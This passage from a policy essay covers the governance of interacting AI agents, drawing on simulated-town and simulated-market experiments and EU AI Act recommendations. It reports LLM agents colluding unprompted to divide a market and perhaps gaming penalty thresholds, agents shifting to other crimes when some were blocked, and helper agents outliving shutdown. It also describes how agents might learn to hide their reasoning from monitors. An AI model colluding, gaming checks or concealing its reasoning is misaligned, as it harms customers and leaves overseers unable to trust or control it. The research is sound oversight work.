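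Logs and identifiers do little by themselves. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues signed every action in their simulated town but enforced no rules, crime did not change meaningfully. Logs help after the event, when somebody with the power to act reads them.

### Outside reports and joint investigations

Outsiders sometimes notice problems that no company can see in its own logs, such as several companies' agents all treating the same group of customers badly. Nugteren recommends letting users, researchers and civil-society groups send the authorities evidence of suspected multi-agent incidents. There is practical support for listening to them, since outside researchers had already uncovered both the RubyGems and the German wiki cases.

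Reporting has to be easy. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, agents reported between 4% and 16% of crimes when they had to walk to a police station to do so, and about a third when they could report from anywhere. Simulated agents are a poor guide to human behaviour, but finding the right office is a problem in the real world too. OpenAI's report about Australia's Medicare portal, for example, went to a general public inbox.

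Open reporting also attracts mistaken and malicious complaints. Nugteren therefore asks for "substantiated" notifications, and an authority can question a company because of a report without treating the report as proof. The company would then spend some time responding to a false report, but would not be fined because of it.

An authority that receives a good report may still need several companies' records, as in the hospital example, where no vendor could explain the late alarms using only its own logs. Nugteren wants guidance on when companies should investigate jointly, the minimum they should share, and the AI Office's role when an incident crosses borders.

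The companies may be reluctant to share logs, since doing so can expose trade secrets or help a victim sue them. Agreeing on the procedure in advance would help, because no company would yet know whether it will be at fault. A marketplace that already has common rules can make such an agreement a condition of entry. On the open internet, only an authority with the legal power to demand records could replace that agreement.

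### Which steps need new law?

Nugteren makes nine recommendations and presents them as achievable through guidelines, technical standards and more expertise at the AI Office. Only the first mentions a delegated act, which lets the European Commission change details of an existing law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Nugteren is optimistic about some of the others, because guidelines can explain a duty but cannot create one.

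| Recommendation | Possible under current law | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consider making agents high-risk above some level of autonomy or capability | Delegated act, within the eight areas of Annex III | A threshold for every area |
| 2. Require tests of interactions | Guidelines for high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk | A duty for most other agents |
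| 3. Set standards for identifiers, secure communication and logs | Voluntary standards | Compulsory identifiers for all agents |
| 4. Document how a system behaves with others | Guidelines on existing documentation duties | A duty for most other agents |
| 5. Tell people when several agents contributed to an output | Doubtful, because Article 50 is about dealing with AI at all | Probably an amendment to Article 50 |
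| 6. Provide templates for organisations that buy agents | Yes | Nothing |
| 7. Guide joint investigations | Yes, with voluntary cooperation | Compulsory sharing between companies |
| 8. Accept reports from outsiders | Yes | A duty to act on them |
| 9. Build expertise and cooperation between authorities | Yes | Nothing |

Recommendations 6, 8 and 9 could begin at once and would cost little. A larger problem is that recommendations 2 and 4 would improve tests and documents only for products that already have heavy duties. The three energy firms, whose agents are not high-risk, would still have no duty to test for a surge.

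### Penalties in a simulated market

Better information does not stop agents from doing something profitable, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied whether published rules with automatic penalties would stop them. Two language-model agents ran rival firms that could each make the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and a larger total meant a lower price. Neither agent had instructions to collude.

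The firms could gain by dividing the market so that each made only one product. In an earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated, the price of each product started at $100 and fell by $0.50 for each unit of it the firms made. Each firm could make one of the products for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If both firms competed, the price would be $63.33 and each would earn about $1,444 a round. If each made only its cheaper product, the price would rise to $70 and each would earn $1,800.

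The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program watched for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product, and issued warnings, then fines, then a temporary suspension. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The rules were public, the agents received a notice of their status every round, and a firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour.

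Penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit if:

probability of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

Dividing the market brings each firm an extra $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so it deters collusion if the program catches the firm at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, the program needs to catch the firm only 20% of the time.

The experiment used three language models, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 games in each condition, for a total of 90 games per condition. The researchers scored each game from 0 (no collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much more divided production was than expected under competition.

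| Condition | Average score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 64 of 90 runs | 45 of 90 runs |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 62 of 90 runs | 40 of 90 runs |
| Published rules with penalties | 1.82 | 22 of 90 runs | 5 of 90 runs |

The ban alone made little difference overall. It seemed to help a pair of Grok-4 Fast agents, but a pair of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with the ban than without it. Penalties lowered the average score for all six pairs. The threat alone was not enough, since the program had to issue a warning or a stronger measure in 81 of the 90 runs. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the regular notices, because the agents received both.

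A more serious doubt is that the score depended on much the same thing the program penalised, which was firms concentrating on one product. The agents might have learned to avoid that pattern while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that came from the fines, so the figure doesn't show how much customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds.

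A real marketplace would also find it harder to choose those thresholds, because it does not know each seller's costs and so cannot calculate the competitive outcome. It can partly compensate by starting with warnings, which do little damage if they are wrong. The program in the experiment was cautious in this way, refusing 244 requests for a suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough.

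Despite these doubts, the program could respond to collusion without evidence of an agreement or of how the collusion had begun, because it reacted to what the firms produced. Competition law generally cannot do this. A marketplace could write similar rules into its contracts with sellers, even where the law permits sellers to react to each other's prices.

### Blocking actions instead of punishing them

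In a simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared punishing agents for theft, arson, punching and intimidation with using software to block those actions before they took effect. Penalties did not reduce crime. Over five runs in each condition, the agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 when witnesses could report them, 260 when signed records could prove the reports, and none when the software blocked the actions.

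The zero is unsurprising because the software made the crimes impossible. The failure of punishment is more informative, although few agents had reported crimes in that study. When agents could report from anywhere, the signed records proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses, and crimes over five runs fell from 154 to 118. But agents typically committed another crime within one simulated hour of being penalised.

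The rule for deterring a profit-seeking firm, that the expected penalty must exceed the gain, helps to explain this. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain. Agents would have had to report at least 38% of intimidations for the penalty to outweigh it.

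Even a larger penalty might not have worked, because most of the crimes came from the one agent whose prompt called for conflict. The firms in the simulated market, by contrast, were instructed to make a profit, and a fine took away the profit they were pursuing. Penalties on an agent therefore seem to work only if they reduce what it was instructed to seek, and a regulator may not know those instructions. A fine on the owner avoids this problem if somebody can identify the owner.

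Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another experiment that supports prevention. In a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade produced better results than penalties or a court that checked complaints.

But software can block only the actions somebody has listed. When the researchers allowed a limited amount of each crime, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and began punching instead. One answer is to list permitted actions instead, so that agents may do only what their task requires. This blocks unforeseen actions as well as familiar ones. It would have helped against the attack on Hugging Face, where agents used channels and servers they didn't need. It would not have helped the family with the burst pipe, because lowering the heating and opening a vent were part of the agents' task.

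### When the rule-keeper cheats

Blocking and punishing both depend on whoever applies the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them run the system that checked every action. While that organisation was honest, the agents committed no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes over five runs. It upheld none of the 42 complaints agents made about them, but all 55 false reports it filed against innocent agents.

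The researchers then had each organisation check every action for itself, and an action took effect only if the other organisations accepted it. The same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The agents themselves did not protect against a dishonest host. They kept filing complaints that had no effect, and none of them proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

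The result needs some caution because all three researchers helped design the record-keeping system that did so well. They limited the effect of that conflict of interest by publishing their plans before the main runs, along with their code and data. The simulated agents also could not attack the system itself, which real ones might try. The weakness the researchers found in central control is still real, because a company that joins a rival's platform often cannot check whether the platform treats everyone alike.

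### Slowing and stopping agents

Trading halts work because an exchange can respond to a price move without knowing its cause. For markets where AI agents trade, Reid and colleagues propose similar controls, such as limits on how fast agents can act, pauses when their combined activity crosses a threshold, and a mandatory delay before a decision takes effect.

They describe a market in which many people use agents to find the cheapest supplier of energy or insurance. Suppose 100,000 households use such agents, and one energy supplier cuts its price slightly. All 100,000 households apply to it on the same day. It can't serve that many at the lower price, so it raises the price again. The agents then all leave for the next cheapest supplier, where the same thing happens. If each household could switch only on one fixed day in every 30, and these days were spread evenly, no more than about 3,300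 households would apply on any day. Suppliers could then adjust their prices gradually.

Like a price limit, this delay works even if nobody predicted the behaviour, but it costs households money. If a new supplier would save each household €5 a month and the average wait is half a month, the households lose €250,000 in total each time they all switch. A pause that begins only when switching becomes unusually fast would cost less in ordinary months, but it would not delay the first wave of switches, and someone would have to choose the threshold.

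Agents may also learn to stay just below a threshold, so Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the trigger secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead published their whole rulebook so that firms could see what would happen to them and why. A marketplace could publish the conduct it forbids and the penalties, and keep only the exact trigger secret. A seller that lost its place would then need an independent auditor to confirm that the marketplace had applied the same trigger to everyone.

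An agent can start other agents to help with its task, and these may keep running after the first one is shut down. A company can reduce this risk by passing the shutdown order to every helper, setting a time limit on each one, and capping how many can run at once. A legal power to order a shutdown would achieve little against agents that lack these controls.

### Who could hold the power to stop them?

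The answer depends on who governs the agents. The table applies Reid and colleagues' three settings to the main controls.

| Control | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | It tests the whole group | The rules can require joint tests | Each company tests against imitations of likely partners |
| Identifiers and logs | It issues identifiers and keeps all the logs | Members use a shared identity system and sign their logs | Only volunteers take part |
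| Limits on behaviour | It sets every agent's permissions | The rules bind members, and an operator monitors the group | Each company restricts its own agents and distrusts others |
| Stopping | It can shut down every agent | The operator can pause activity or suspend a member | Each company can stop only its own agents |

Reid and colleagues find that no single operator in an open environment can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. A payment network could stop part of it by declining agents' purchases, a directory of software tools by withdrawing a faulty tool, and a model's developer by cutting off its customers' access. But if an attack used 70 agents running on each of ten companies' models, cutting off one company's model would leave 630 agents running. Nobody could cut off agents whose owners run the model on their own computers.

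The companies that could act have no established forum for agreeing on a joint halt. They also don't know what legal protection they would have if an innocent business lost money during the halt. A cautious company might therefore wait for others to act first.

Public authorities have legal powers but act slowly. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order developers of general-purpose models to take corrective measures. Such an order could deal with a model that behaves dangerously for weeks, but it would come too late to stop a failure that spreads in minutes.

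The legal power to pause an activity would be better held by whoever already measures that activity and can interrupt it. For the sudden demand from 200,000 electric cars, that is the grid operator. For shopping agents, it might be a payment network. A law could name who holds the power for each kind of infrastructure, specify what the holder must measure, and protect it from lawsuits over pauses that follow the rules. Each pause should be short and end automatically, and the holder should have to explain it afterwards, because a company that can stop its customers' agents can also use that power against a competitor.

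Two agents may exchange messages directly over the internet, without a payment network, marketplace or shared tool whose operator could intervene. The only available limits are then those each company sets for its own agents, such as caps on spending or on actions per hour. These caps do not prevent a group failure, but they limit how much each agent can add to it.

### What the controls would cost

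Logs that help investigators can also expose personal information and business secrets. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' system, every participant receives a copy of every entry, including any personal data an agent records. Less intrusive methods exist for some purposes. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. An agent can also use cryptography to prove that its owner has enough money without revealing the balance.

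Investigators learn a lot from the written reasoning that language-model agents produce as they work. But if a developer trains agents to avoid reasoning that sets off a monitor's alarm, they may learn to hide the reasoning while keeping the behaviour, which makes them harder to monitor. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers not to use monitors' scores in training.

Many of these controls would be expensive for small firms, because a series of 300 joint tests costs a company with ten customers about as much as one with a million. Lawmakers could exempt firms below a certain size. If the exemption covered providers whose agents can switch less than 50 MW of demand at once, a firm serving 1,000 homes would be exempt because its agents would control only 5 MW. But 200 such firms would control 1,000 MW, and if they all used the same model, their agents might all start charging at once.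 Someone who can see the total, such as the model's developer or the grid operator, would still have to monitor it.

Controls against collusion can also hinder useful cooperation. Limiting how agents talk gives them fewer ways to fix prices, but also fewer ways to share the facts they need. Anthropic's groups of four agents often chose the wrong option even when they could talk. Requiring structured messages hinders cooperation less than banning messages completely. Reid and colleagues describe a company assistant that sends a booking agent a travel request in ordinary prose and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the trip starts from head office and buys the wrong flight. If the request is sent as a form, the empty field makes the booking agent stop and ask.

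Security measures can make even a single agent less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a design that protects an agent from malicious instructions by restricting what it can do. An agent with this design solved 77% of a set of test tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That reduction may be acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account but not for one that recommends films.

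Shared controls also create a single point of failure. If every agent in a market depends on one identity service, a fault there could stop legitimate trade, and a criminal who took control of it could let in thousands of false agents. Having each company check every action itself removes this weakness, but each must then keep its own copy of the records, which adds to the burden on small firms and the loss of privacy. For ordinary shopping, an honest central operator with regular outside audits is probably the better compromise. Checks by each company are easier to justify where rivals have strong reasons to cheat and one false record could do serious harm.
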